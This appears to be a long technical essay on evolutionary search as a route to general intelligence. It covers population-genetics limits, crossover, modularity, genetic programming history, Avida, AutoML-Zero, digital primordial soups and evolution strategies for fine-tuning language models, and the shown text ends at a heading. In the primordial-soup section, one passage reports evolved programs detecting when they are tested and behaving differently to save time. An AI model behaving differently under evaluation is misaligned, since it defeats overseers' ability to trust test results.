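Other methods can learn parity easily. Each example of a situation with its correct response gives one equation, and slightly more than 1,000 random examples are usually enough to work out which of 1,000 inputs matter. Evolution can't do this because selection uses only a total score, not the individual answers. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) states that a class of functions is evolvable if and only if a learner could learn it using only the correlations between its guesses and the target.

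Natural selection produced brains, so the steps leading to them can't all have been parity-like problems. Valiant's results don't show whether some of them were. They do suggest that a breeding loop loses a lot of information by reducing each test to one number, since a person reading the failed cases might see the cause immediately.

### Spreading through a population

In nature, even a useful mutation usually disappears. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the standard formula for its chance of spreading. If carriers have 1 + s times as many children as everyone else, a single new copy has about a 2s chance of spreading through the population. A 3% advantage, which is large for a mutation, therefore gives only about a 6% chance.

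The reason is luck in the first few generations. If the number of children varies in the usual random way, more than a third of first carriers have none at all. The mutation dies out exactly when every child's line dies out, so its chance p of surviving satisfies

1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p),

which gives p ≈ 2s when s is small.

A mutation with advantage s that survives then needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. With a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, that is about 768 generations. The wait for a mutation that survives can be even longer. In a population of a million, with Yudkowsky's copying error rate of one in 100 million per DNA base, a particular mutation appears about once in 100 generations. If it has a 6% chance of surviving each time it appears, the average wait is about 1,700 generations, and the spread takes about 900 more.

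Genes that depend on each other generally have to spread through a population one after the other. In Yudkowsky's example, gene A is useful by itself, but gene B gives a 5% advantage only to animals that also have A. When 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and a new copy of B has a 0.1% chance of spreading. Once everyone has A, the chance is 10%. A complex adaptation may need a long series of such genes. Each takes about a thousand generations to spread, so the whole series takes millions of years, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

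Genetic algorithms avoid some of this delay. They can always copy their best candidate, so a good mutation need not be lost by chance. Their selection can also be far stronger than nature's, so good mutations spread in fewer generations. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that hundreds of rounds of testing may be acceptable if each round takes little enough computation. But none of this helps the search find B before A is in place.

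### How much can selection add in one generation?

We can also measure evolution's speed by the information it adds to a genome. Halving the possibilities supplies one bit. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has kept one in eight, which supplies three bits. In 1961, the geneticist Motoo Kimura used this kind of reasoning to argue that a population which doubles and then loses half its members can gain at most one bit per generation. Robert Worden extended the limit to sexual reproduction in 1995.

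The physicist David MacKay disagreed in 1999. In his model, each of the G bits in a genome is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. With recombination (crossover), it gains about √G bits per generation.

Suppose G is 10,000 and the genomes start out random. Individuals have 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so removing the less fit half raises the average by about 40. It also reduces the variation that further selection depends on. Mutation can restore variation, but it also damages good bits, and the damage gets worse as the genomes improve. Crossover restores it by shuffling the survivors' bits, which leaves the average unchanged. With crossover, a large enough population could get nearly every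 bit right in about 250 generations, compared with 5,000 at one bit per generation.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, calls MacKay's assumption that fitness is the sum of the bits absurd. A protein's usefulness depends on how its whole chain folds, and a series of chemical reactions fails if one of its enzymes fails. He says that fitness is at least a product of many terms, so a single zero term makes fitness zero. He also objects to counting good bits in the genome, since selection depends on the information expressed in the body and behaviour.

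Survival in MacKay's model depends only on rank, so the result would be the same if every good bit multiplied fitness by the same amount instead of adding to it. This weakens the point about products. But the model does fail when parts are worthless without each other, for the same reason that such parts slow down the single-parent algorithm.

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky accepted the limit of one bit per generation and calculated from it that the meaningful part of the human genome could be at most 25 megabytes. He then wrote a simulation with recombination to check this, and it didn't give the expected result. He added a note advising readers not to cite his calculation, although he still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the observed history of life.

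Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C.

- N is the population size.
- k is the number of parents that selection chooses for each child, so it is 1 or 2.
- C measures how unequal the chances of reproducing are. It is one bit if only the fitter half can breed.

Hledík and colleagues define information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of outcomes from what chance alone would produce. Their limit is N times higher than Kimura's and Worden's, but a population gets near it only when selection on each part of the genome is weak. Under very strong selection, the population can reach only roughly the old limit. They calculate that selection could in theory specify a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations, though they doubt that this happened.

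In a genetic algorithm, N is also the number of tests in each generation. If only the better half breeds, the limit is therefore one bit per test when each offspring has one parent, and two bits when it has two. At two bits per test, a program containing a million bits of useful information would need at least half a million tests. That is not many, so this limit can't be what makes evolving a complex program impractical. The more likely obstacle is the fitness landscape, because on most landscapes a search gets nowhere near the limit.

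Worden's limit of one bit per generation means that, at 20 years per generation, human evolution added at most 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, in the last two million years. Worden concludes that very little of the human brain's design can be new compared with what mammals already had. If he is right, the step from an ape-like program to a human-like one might also be small. It could still be hard to find, because 50 bits that all have to be right at once take about 10¹⁵ guesses.

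### Can crossover make the leap?

Crossover can speed up an easy climb, but it can also help when several bits have to change together. Suppose two parents each have five wrong bits, with none in common. They differ in ten places, and at each of these one parent has the right bit. A child that takes each bit from either parent at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. The chance that mutation alone corrects all five wrong bits in one parent is about 1 in 2.7 × 10¹⁵.

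Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener proved in 2002 that crossover can speed up leaps of this sort, at least when k is small and crossover is rare. But it is hard to keep suitable parents in the population, because selection tends to fill it with close relatives that are all missing the same five bits, and crossover between them cannot supply those bits. The proof also applies only to bit strings, not to programs, where the pieces of two parents may not fit together.

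### Changing the goal

A search can also go faster if the goal keeps changing, provided that the goals have parts in common. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed this by evolving circuits of simple logic gates. One goal was

(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z),

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is on. The other goal was the same except that OR replaced AND. Every 20 generations the computer switched from one to the other.

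When the goal stayed constant, evolution usually produced compact circuits with no separable parts. *Evolution of Modularity* describes the typical outputs of genetic algorithms as "a mess". When the goal kept switching, evolution produced circuits with two XOR modules and a third module that combined their outputs. These circuits were slightly bigger, with 11 gates instead of 10 in one example, but a few wiring changes adapted them when the goal changed.

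Switching goals also reduced the number of generations needed to solve a goal from scratch, especially for harder goals. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reports that the speed-up for circuits grew roughly as T^0.7, where T is the time needed with a constant goal. If one goal takes 100 times as long as another without switching, its speed-up is about 25 times larger, so with switching it takes only about four times as long. Simulations of folding RNA molecules showed a similar pattern. Switching between random, unrelated goals rarely helped and usually disrupted the search.

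Kashtan and colleagues then proved a speed-up in a much simpler system. Its smallest version takes two inputs, x and y, and outputs ax + by, where a and b are numbers. One goal is to output 1 when x = 1 and y = 1, which requires a + b = 1. The other is to output 1 when x = 1 and y = −1, which requires a − b = 1. A small penalty, ε(a² + b²), favours values of a and b close to zero.

With only the first goal, the system moves quickly to the line a + b = 1, then slowly along it towards the optimal solution, a = b = ½. The slope along the line is very gentle, so this takes time proportional to 1/ε. When the two goals alternate, the system moves towards each line in turn and soon reaches the point where they cross, a = 1 and b = 0. That solution is modular because the output doesn't depend on y. The time needed no longer depends on ε, so the speed-up grows as ε shrinks.

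This proof only partly explains the speed-up in the circuit simulations. With a constant goal, the model meets the goal quickly and spends the rest of the time making its solution more economical, whereas in the simulations the slow part was meeting the goal. The model also has no local optima, and its numbers change by following the slope of the landscape rather than by random mutation, although Kashtan and colleagues report similar results with a genetic algorithm. For anything as complicated as a circuit, the evidence for the speed-up comes from simulations.

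The earlier formula shows the benefit of modules, however. Finding six bits that must change together in a string of 1,000 takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ tests. If the bits form two modules of three, and the fitness function rewards each module separately, the search takes about 5 billion tests. The designer therefore has to find goals that reward the right parts, and keep varying those goals. When Kashtan and colleagues stopped changing the goal in their model, its modules gradually disappeared.

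### Better mutations

Changing goals may also make mutations more likely to help. Merav Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) found in *Facilitated Variation* that genomes evolved under related goals develop "trigger" positions, where a small mutation makes a large and often useful change to one module without disturbing the others. Mutation is still random, but more of the genomes it can easily reach are worth trying. These genomes hold information about past goals, so the advantage carries over only to new goals that resemble them. This evidence also comes from simulations.

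Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, took the idea of powerful mutations to an extreme in a toy model that he could analyse mathematically. His organism is a program, and each mutation is also a program, which takes the organism as input and outputs a new one. Each extra bit in a mutation halves the chance of drawing it. The organism's task is to approximate from below Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program will eventually stop. No program can compute all of Ω's digits, so the organism can always improve.

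An organism can start at 0 and improve through mutations that add ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, each of which survives only if the total is still below Ω. Chaitin compared three ways of getting the first N binary digits right:

- **Exhaustive search** guesses all the digits together, which takes a time that grows exponentially with N.
- **Intelligent design** tries the mutations in the best order, which takes about N steps.
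- **Cumulative evolution** draws mutations at random but keeps every success. The instruction "add 1/2ᵏ" is short, so it turns up about once in k draws, apart from logarithmic factors. Waiting for N of these in turn takes about N² draws, again with logarithmic factors.

For N = 1,000, exhaustive search takes about 10³⁰¹ steps, design takes a thousand, and evolution takes some multiple of a million. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) describes Chaitin's evolution as fairly close to an intelligent solution. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) stresses that its speed depends on the kind of mutation, since it would take exponential time if mutations were drawn uniformly at random.

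Chaitin proved his result for a model that strongly favors evolution. Every correct digit raises the score, so the organism never gets stuck on a local optimum. The model also needs an oracle, an imaginary device that can always determine whether the new total is below Ω, which no real computer can do. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) reports that Abrahão later proved a similar result for programs with limited running time. In that version, evolution is expected to reach n bits of complexity after about n²(log n)² mutations.

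## What has evolution without language models produced?

People were evolving programs decades before most of this theory existed. How much we can learn from each attempt about evolving a general intelligence depends on how far it got and how much people had supplied beforehand.

### Short programs and small machines

In the first part of *A Learning Machine* (1958), Richard Friedberg described a procedure that improved a program by trying many versions. It kept a score for each candidate instruction at each place in the program, and favoured those that had appeared most often in successful runs. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he was a second-year medical student and ran the tests on an IBM 704 computer.

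The programs had 64 instructions and ran on a very simple simulated machine. One task was to read two bits and store a 1 if both were 1. The procedure solved some tasks of this kind, but Marvin Minsky reported in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* that it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would. Changing one instruction usually didn't change the result, so the procedure spent most of its time testing near-copies of failed programs, which were less varied than new random programs would have been.

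In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) made several changes and concluded that scoring individual instructions could help. Minsky disagreed, because the improved version was still slightly worse than chance and he thought each change had helped only by making the search more random. The clearest success came from dividing a problem into parts and solving them in order of difficulty, a method that didn't use the scores.

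Minsky thought the underlying problem was assigning credit. An instruction is useful only as part of a group, so rewarding it on its own achieves little. He expected that a machine would need to work through a graded series of easier problems to solve hard ones, unless it started with advanced abilities or had access to "the fantastic exploratory processes found perhaps only in the history of organic evolution".

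Fogel, Owens and Walsh explicitly proposed evolution as a path to AI in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (1965). They evolved finite-state machines, which have a fixed set of internal states and respond to each input symbol by moving to another state and outputting a symbol. In their book *Artificial intelligence through simulated evolution* (1966), they treated intelligence as the ability to predict one's surroundings and respond suitably, so they scored the machines on predicting the next symbol in a sequence.

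Course slides on the book, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*, describe the experiments. The search began with copies of a five-state machine. In each generation, the best three machines produced three mutated offspring, and the best three of the six survived. One run found perfect predictors of the repeating pattern 101110011101 after 19 symbols.

Another sequence had a 1 in every prime-numbered position and a 0 elsewhere. A machine with very few states did well on it, because primes become rarer and predicting 0 almost every time is nearly always right. When Fogel and colleagues gave more credit for predicting the rarer symbol, the machines learned that multiples of 2 and 3 are not prime. The researchers also tried to sort 16 signals into four groups of similar ones. Each machine predicted its own signal well, but none grouped the signals as people would.

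Twenty years later, *Artificial Intelligence Through Evolutionary Programming* (Fogel and Fogel, 1986) tested the same 12-symbol pattern on machines with up to 50 states. The larger machines did not learn it any faster. Evolution slowed down as machines grew because a smaller share of mutations helped. The paper also tested evolution on the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers, where each digit is the last digit of the sum of the previous two. After 3,020 predictions, 42% had been correct, compared with 10% for random guessing.

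Larger computers made somewhat richer behaviour possible. *The Genesys System* describes a population of simulated ants on a machine with about 16,000 processors. The ants could sense and move from the start, but had no built-in ability to follow a trail. After 100 to 200 generations, a large fraction of them could follow a crooked, broken trail almost perfectly.

### Koza's inventions and de Garis's brain

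John Koza made genetic programming widely known in the 1990s and applied it to engineering. He called a result "human-competitive" if it met an outside standard, for example by matching a patented invention or a result that experts had thought worth publishing. By 2003 he and his colleagues had counted 36 such results. Of these, 21 duplicated or infringed earlier patents, and two were patentable new inventions.

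Many of the evolved designs were electrical circuits. Each genome was a program that started with a simple circuit and added and connected components. A standard circuit simulator then calculated how the finished circuit would behave. For a filter meant to pass low frequencies and block high ones, the fitness function added up the circuit's errors at many frequencies. Evolution arrived at the ladder-shaped design that George Campbell of AT&T had patented in 1917.

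These were real inventions, and the programs contained no filter designs to copy. But Koza's team supplied the components, the starting circuit, an accurate simulator and an exact description of the desired behaviour. Selection could also favour partial improvements throughout the search, because a mediocre filter scores better than a useless one. People still use genetic programming, especially to find formulas that fit data.

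In 1993, at the ATR laboratories in Kyoto, Hugo de Garis began a more ambitious project to evolve an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. His team planned to evolve small neural networks separately and then connect them. A special-purpose computer, the CAM-Brain Machine, could evolve each network in hardware. Its design allowed for 64,640 networks of up to 1,152 neurons each, or about 75 million neurons in total. The finished brain was supposed to control a robot kitten.

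De Garis moved in 2000 to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels that went bankrupt the next year. He continued his work at universities in the United States and China until he retired in 2010, but never built a working brain.

Money was the immediate reason for the failure, but the plan also had a problem that faster hardware could not solve. Someone had to decide what each network should do and write a fitness function for it. At half an hour per network, one person would need about 16 working years to do this for all 64,640. That person would also need to know which 64,640 abilities make up a brain and how to connect them.

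### Avida

Avida is a simulated world in which programs copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for processing time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to test whether evolution could build a complicated ability from simpler ones.

Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program of 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions let the program copy itself efficiently, and the rest did nothing. The copies competed for space, and each birth replaced an existing program. Programs ran faster if they evolved any of nine logic functions, which take one or two 32-bit numbers as input. The simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32.

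EQU outputs a 1 in every position where its two inputs agree. Avida's only built-in logic operation was NAND, which outputs a 0 when both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. Building EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions that move numbers to the right places. The shortest EQU program that Lenski and colleagues wrote themselves had 19 instructions.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
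|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed despite testing more genomes, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million in the first row. Fifty failures rule out a success rate close to the 46% in the first row, but they are consistent with a rate of up to about 6%, so EQU might still be able to evolve this way. No single simpler function or pair of simpler functions was essential.

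Lenski and colleagues could trace every ancestor of a successful program. In the population they studied most closely, EQU first appeared after 111 steps, counting only generations in which a child differed from its parent. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The program that first performed EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Simpler functions also needed 22 of those 35.

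The mutation just before EQU appeared broke the program's NAND function and cut its fitness by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation in the program that performed EQU, EQU stopped working. Of the 23 successful populations, five had a harmful mutation immediately before EQU, and in three of them EQU depended on it. A rule that accepts only improvements would have blocked these particular routes.

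A single mutation completed EQU in 19 populations, and a double mutation did so in the other four. Earlier selection for simpler functions had already assembled most of the parts, so one or two mutations could produce what looks like a large leap.

One could object that Lenski and colleagues arranged for EQU to evolve by rewarding its building blocks. They reply that evolutionary theory requires this, because a complex feature should evolve only if simpler versions are useful too. This is a good answer about biology, but it is less helpful for building AGI because, unlike with EQU, nobody can list the simpler abilities to reward.

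### Evolving parts of machine learning

Evolution has also improved systems that learn by gradient descent. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google evolved AmoebaNet, a neural network that classifies images. Evolution chose the operations in a small block and how they were connected, and the network repeated that block many times. Gradient descent trained the parameters of every candidate. (Other researchers have evolved the parameters themselves with evolution strategies.)

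The evolutionary search that produced AmoebaNet, an image classifier, tested 20,000 small networks and took 450 graphics processors about a week. It discarded the oldest network each time instead of the worst, so a design could survive only if its descendants also did well. AmoebaNet scored 82.8% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, compared with 82.7% for a similarly sized network designed by reinforcement learning from the same components. A larger AmoebaNet reached 83.9%, a record at the time.

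Few people use AmoebaNet now. In 2019, EfficientNet, another Google network, used 66 million parameters to match an enlarged AmoebaNet that had 557 million. AmoebaNet's designers took the set of components from earlier human work, so evolution was searching among arrangements that were mostly reasonable already.

AutoML-Zero (2020), by Real, Chen Liang and colleagues, removed much of that help. Its candidates were short programs with three parts, which set up memory, made a prediction and learned from the correct answer. All three began empty. Mutation could insert or change basic mathematical operations, such as adding numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. Even for a trivial task, as few as one program in 10¹² might work, so random search was impractical.

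With thousands of processors running for days, evolution rediscovered linear models, small neural networks and training by gradient descent. It also found refinements such as averaging the parameters over time. The best program distinguished pairs of image categories with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for a hand-designed linear model and 82.2% for a simple neural network.

AutoML-Zero is probably the closest that evolution without a language model has come to inventing machine learning from scratch. But the images were tiny, the network had only two layers, and people had supplied the three-part structure, the labelled examples and the matrix operations. Its classifier did not become a practical tool.

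The same approach did produce one. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Xiangning Chen, Liang and colleagues evolved an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's parameters. They started from AdamW, a widely used optimiser, and spent about 3,000 days of processor time on Google's TPU chips. People then simplified the best program into Lion:

```
step      = sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × g)
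parameter = parameter − rate × (step + decay × parameter)
m         = 0.99 × m + 0.01 × g
```

Here g is the current gradient and m is a running average of earlier ones. Lion uses only the sign of their combination, so every parameter moves by the same amount, apart from the decay term, which pulls each parameter towards zero. Lion stores one running average per parameter, where AdamW stores two.

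Compared with AdamW, Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of some networks by up to 2 percentage points and cut the computation for one kind of pretraining by up to a factor of five. The gains were much smaller on some other tasks and disappeared when each step used only a few examples. Google has used Lion in its search advertising, and it is available for common machine-learning software, but it has not replaced AdamW as the usual choice.

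### Replicators from random code

In all these projects, people wrote the breeding loop or the first self-copying program. Other researchers study whether reproduction can appear by itself. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes two early cases. Thomas Ray's Tierra began with a hand-written replicator, whose descendants evolved into parasites and partners of other programs. Koza found self-copying programs by random search, then improved them with genetic programming.

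In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a digital "primordial soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result as one program and split it again. Running programs could overwrite themselves and their partners. A program that copied itself over its partner became more common, even though nothing rewarded copying. Self-replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds, and removing random mutation made little difference.

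No replicators arose in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of program runs. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write by hand was 60 bytes long, far longer than the first replicators in the other languages. They suspected that this length was a large part of the reason none arose.

They also concluded that programs modifying themselves and each other were the main source of replicators. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested this by counting how many programs a search examined, on average, before finding the first replicator:

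| Search method | Programs examined |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but with the number 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup beat uniform random sampling by a factor of about six, but better-chosen random bytes beat the soup by a factor of about 53. The number 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so any byte is 64 places from the matching byte in its partner. A person supplied that knowledge, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, finding a replicator in 94,000 random tries shows that very simple ones are common in this language, and interaction matters more for spreading them than for finding them.

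*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) added problems to solve. The researchers placed 524,288 random 32-byte programs in 32 separate areas, each with its own polynomial to calculate, such as n + 1 or n³. A program that calculated its area's polynomial correctly was more likely to interact with another program, but it still had to copy itself.

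Both abilities evolved together. The first successful replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, and as they spread, the population solved fewer problems. Later ones used a built-in instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left most of the program free for arithmetic. Some also evolved to detect when they were being tested and skip their copying code, which saved time. Ofria's programs had also evolved to behave differently during a test.

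As in Avida, simpler tasks were essential for solving harder ones. With no exchange between areas, programs solved nothing harder than linear polynomials. When 5% of attempted pairings drew a partner from the whole population, solutions to easy problems could spread to areas with harder ones. Giving a single problem the entire population, 32 times as many programs, did not make up for the lack of simpler tasks, and giving partial credit for nearly correct answers didn't either.

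Evolving reproduction as well made the problems harder to solve. Cicala and colleagues compared their soup with one in which the computer did the copying:

| Problem | Runs that solved it, evolved copying | Runs that solved it, built-in copying |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic polynomials | about 50–60% | over 96% on average |
| Cubic polynomials | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

The evolved version reached its solutions by more varied routes, but this did not help it solve more problems. Someone trying to build AGI would therefore do better to write the copying code, which is easy, and use evolution to develop the abilities.

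### Why complexity levels off

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much complexity such worlds can produce. So far, complexity has tended to rise for a while and then level off, for several reasons.

Most obviously, the rewards run out. In the Avida population described above, the dominant line could perform all nine functions by its 306th step, and no others were rewarded. In a soup without tasks, a program needs only to copy itself reliably and resist being overwritten. Extra abilities take up space and time, so selection often favours a short replicator over a more capable one.

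Program length can also cap what evolution produces. Cicala and colleagues attribute the ceiling they found partly to their 32-byte limit on programs and partly to the lack of any way for programs to cooperate on a problem. Allowing longer programs would remove the first limit, but bloat in genetic programming shows that programs can grow without getting better.

Copying errors set a further limit. Suppose each instruction has a probability u of being miscopied, and an intact program with L essential instructions reproduces σ times as fast as any damaged version. The intact program can persist only if

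σ × (1 − u)ᴸ > 1, or roughly L < ln(σ) / u.

Avida's substitution rate was 0.0025 per instruction. At that rate, copying errors limit a program to about 1,400 essential instructions, even if it has a 32-fold advantage. A lower error rate would allow longer programs but supply fewer new variants. Avida's programs were still well below this limit, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the same of their replicators, so errors probably didn't stop either system.

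The supply of suitable tasks seems to matter more. When Cicala and colleagues doubled the number of areas to 64, programs evolved that could calculate polynomials up to the sixth degree, still within 32 bytes. But people had to choose those polynomials. POET generates its own tasks, but only the kinds its simulator allows.

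## Can evolution train neural networks as cheaply as gradient descent?

Evolution can also set a network's parameters, which gradient descent did for AmoebaNet. Whether it can do this with a reasonable amount of computation depends mostly on how much information each test provides.

### What one test reveals

To train a network by gradient descent, the computer first runs it on an example, which is called a forward pass, and measures the error. Backpropagation then works back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so computing all 7 billion derivatives for a network with 7 billion parameters takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

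A fitness test takes one forward pass and returns one number. That number measures how well all the parameters work together, but not how much each one contributed. Measuring the effect of each parameter separately would take 7 billion tests per update for a model with 7 billion parameters. Evolution strategies avoid this by perturbing every parameter at once.

### The evolution-strategies update

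Let θ be the list of parameters and F(θ) its score. The computer draws ε, a list with one random number for each parameter, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then tests θ + σε, where σ sets the size of the perturbation. If σ is small,

F(θ + σε) ≈ F(θ) + σ(g·ε).

Here g is the gradient, the list of slopes that backpropagation would calculate, and g·ε is the sum of each slope times its random number.

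Now multiply both sides by ε and average over many draws. The first term disappears because ε averages to zero. In the second, the product of two different random numbers averages to zero and the square of each one averages to one, which leaves σg. Dividing by σ gives the gradient, although nobody has differentiated anything. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this average to update the parameters. With n perturbations and a step size α, the rule is

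θ ← θ + α × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ) / (nσ).

With larger perturbations, the same rule follows the slope of a smoothed version of F, where each point's value is the average score of the points around it. This smoothed version has a slope even where F jumps suddenly.

For example, take two parameters and the score F(x, y) = 10 − (x − 3)² − (y − 1)². At the starting point (0, 0) the score is 0 and the true slopes are 6 and 2. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the computer tests four perturbations:

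| ε | Point tested | Score | Score × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.78 | (0.78, 0.78) |
| (−1, −1) | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.82 | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.38 | (0.38, −0.38) |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.42 | (0.42, −0.42) |

The last column adds up to (2.4, 0.8). Dividing by nσ = 0.4 gives (6, 2), which exactly matches the true slopes. A step with α = 0.1 moves the parameters to (0.6, 0.2), where the score is 3.6.

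These four perturbations balance perfectly, which random ones rarely do. With only the first two, the estimate would be (8, 8), giving y as much credit as x because the two always moved together.

### Noise in many dimensions

This kind of misplaced credit gets worse as the number of parameters grows. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculated by how much. They rescale the scores in each generation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the landscape is a plain slope, only the part of a perturbation that lies along the gradient affects its score, and the averaged update moves a distance α in that direction however many tests there are. In each of the other directions, the random parts don't quite cancel and leave a movement of about α/√N, where N is the number of perturbations. With d parameters there are d − 1 such directions, so

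noise ÷ signal = √((d − 1) / N).

For 7 billion parameters and 30 perturbations, the ratio is about 15,000. Reducing it to 1 would take about 7 billion tests per update, as many as changing the parameters one at a time. Salimans and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of parameters for general non-smooth problems.

### Why thirty tests can be enough

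On these figures, evolution strategies should be hopeless for language models. Yet Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used populations of only 30 to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion parameters. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually for a particular task.)

Moving in a useless direction does no harm if the landscape is flat that way. In a simplified form of Dailey and colleagues' model, the expected gain from one update is

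α|g| − α²C / (2N),

where |g| is the steepness of the slope and C is the downward curvature added up over all directions. The second term is the cost of the noise. It depends on C rather than directly on the number of parameters, and once N is large enough to make it small, more tests hardly help. When Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, the gain per update levelled off at a population of about 30.

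Separate evidence suggests that fine-tuning has few effective dimensions. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a small number of combined parameters could work as well as adjusting all of them. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a later study in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters. Bigger models may also need fewer tests. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which included experiments on school maths problems, cutting the population from 64 to 16 reduced the reward (out of 1) by 0.035 for a model with half a billion parameters, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion.

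Dailey and colleagues also found that for most of the Sudoku training, every perturbed model scored worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving. In so many dimensions, all random perturbations have almost the same length, so curvature lowers all their scores by about the same amount. The remaining differences between the scores show which directions are better. A genetic algorithm that accepted only improvements would have stopped there. Smaller perturbations did produce some models that beat the parent, but training then went more slowly because random fluctuations in the score obscured the real differences.

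Some researchers are less optimistic. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls the direct method "ineffective and unstable" for large language models because its updates lie mostly at right angles to the useful direction, and recommends searching a much smaller space. Both sides agree that the updates are nearly all noise but disagree about how much damage the noise does.

The number of perturbations needed also depends on the kind of reward. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a single pair has been enough with a finely graded reward, while pass-or-fail rewards seem to need about 30. Under pass-or-fail scoring, two slightly different models often get the same score, so comparing them gives no information. Rescaling the scores makes small populations perform worse, because with two candidates the rescaled scores are always +1 and −1, however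 large or small the real difference.

This evidence about small populations and few dimensions comes mainly from models that gradient descent had already trained. A network with random parameters may not have as few directions that matter.

### Games and walking robots

Earlier experiments did start from random parameters, but with much smaller networks. Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to play Atari video games and control simulated robots. These are reinforcement-learning tasks, in which a program learns from rewards instead of correct answers.

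Salimans and colleagues' main advance was a better way to divide the work among processors. Computers that share a gradient normally send each other one number per parameter. Salimans and colleagues gave every processor the same random seeds, so each could reconstruct the others' perturbations and needed to receive only their scores. Using 1,440 processors, they trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes.

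Evolution strategies needed 3 to 10 times as much data as A3C, a standard gradient-based method, to match its final performance on most Atari games. Skipping backpropagation and another component of A3C partly offset this by cutting the computation by a factor of about three. One hour of evolution strategies on many processors took about as much computation as a day of A3C, and scored better on 23 games and worse on 28.

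In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) tested an even simpler method, a genetic algorithm with no crossover and no gradient estimate. The best networks became parents, each child was a copy of a parent with random noise added, and the top network survived unchanged. The algorithm trained networks of over 4 million parameters on 13 Atari games, in about four hours on one powerful desktop computer or one hour on 720 processor cores. DQN, a gradient-based method, took 7 to 10 days.

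The genetic algorithm and DQN each got the best score on three games. The genetic algorithm trained on a billion frames of each game, compared with 200 million for DQN, but used about a fifth as much computation. Testing random networks and keeping the best also beat DQN on three of the games and A3C on six. Such and colleagues suspected that local optima or noisy gradients had limited the gradient-based methods. The result could also mean that a few simple behaviors are enough to score well in some of these games, which would make them an easy test for evolution.

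They also tested the networks on a maze with a deceptive reward, using images as input. Every method that optimized for the reward failed, including evolution strategies. The same genetic algorithm succeeded when it used novelty search instead.

### Pretraining with a million perturbations

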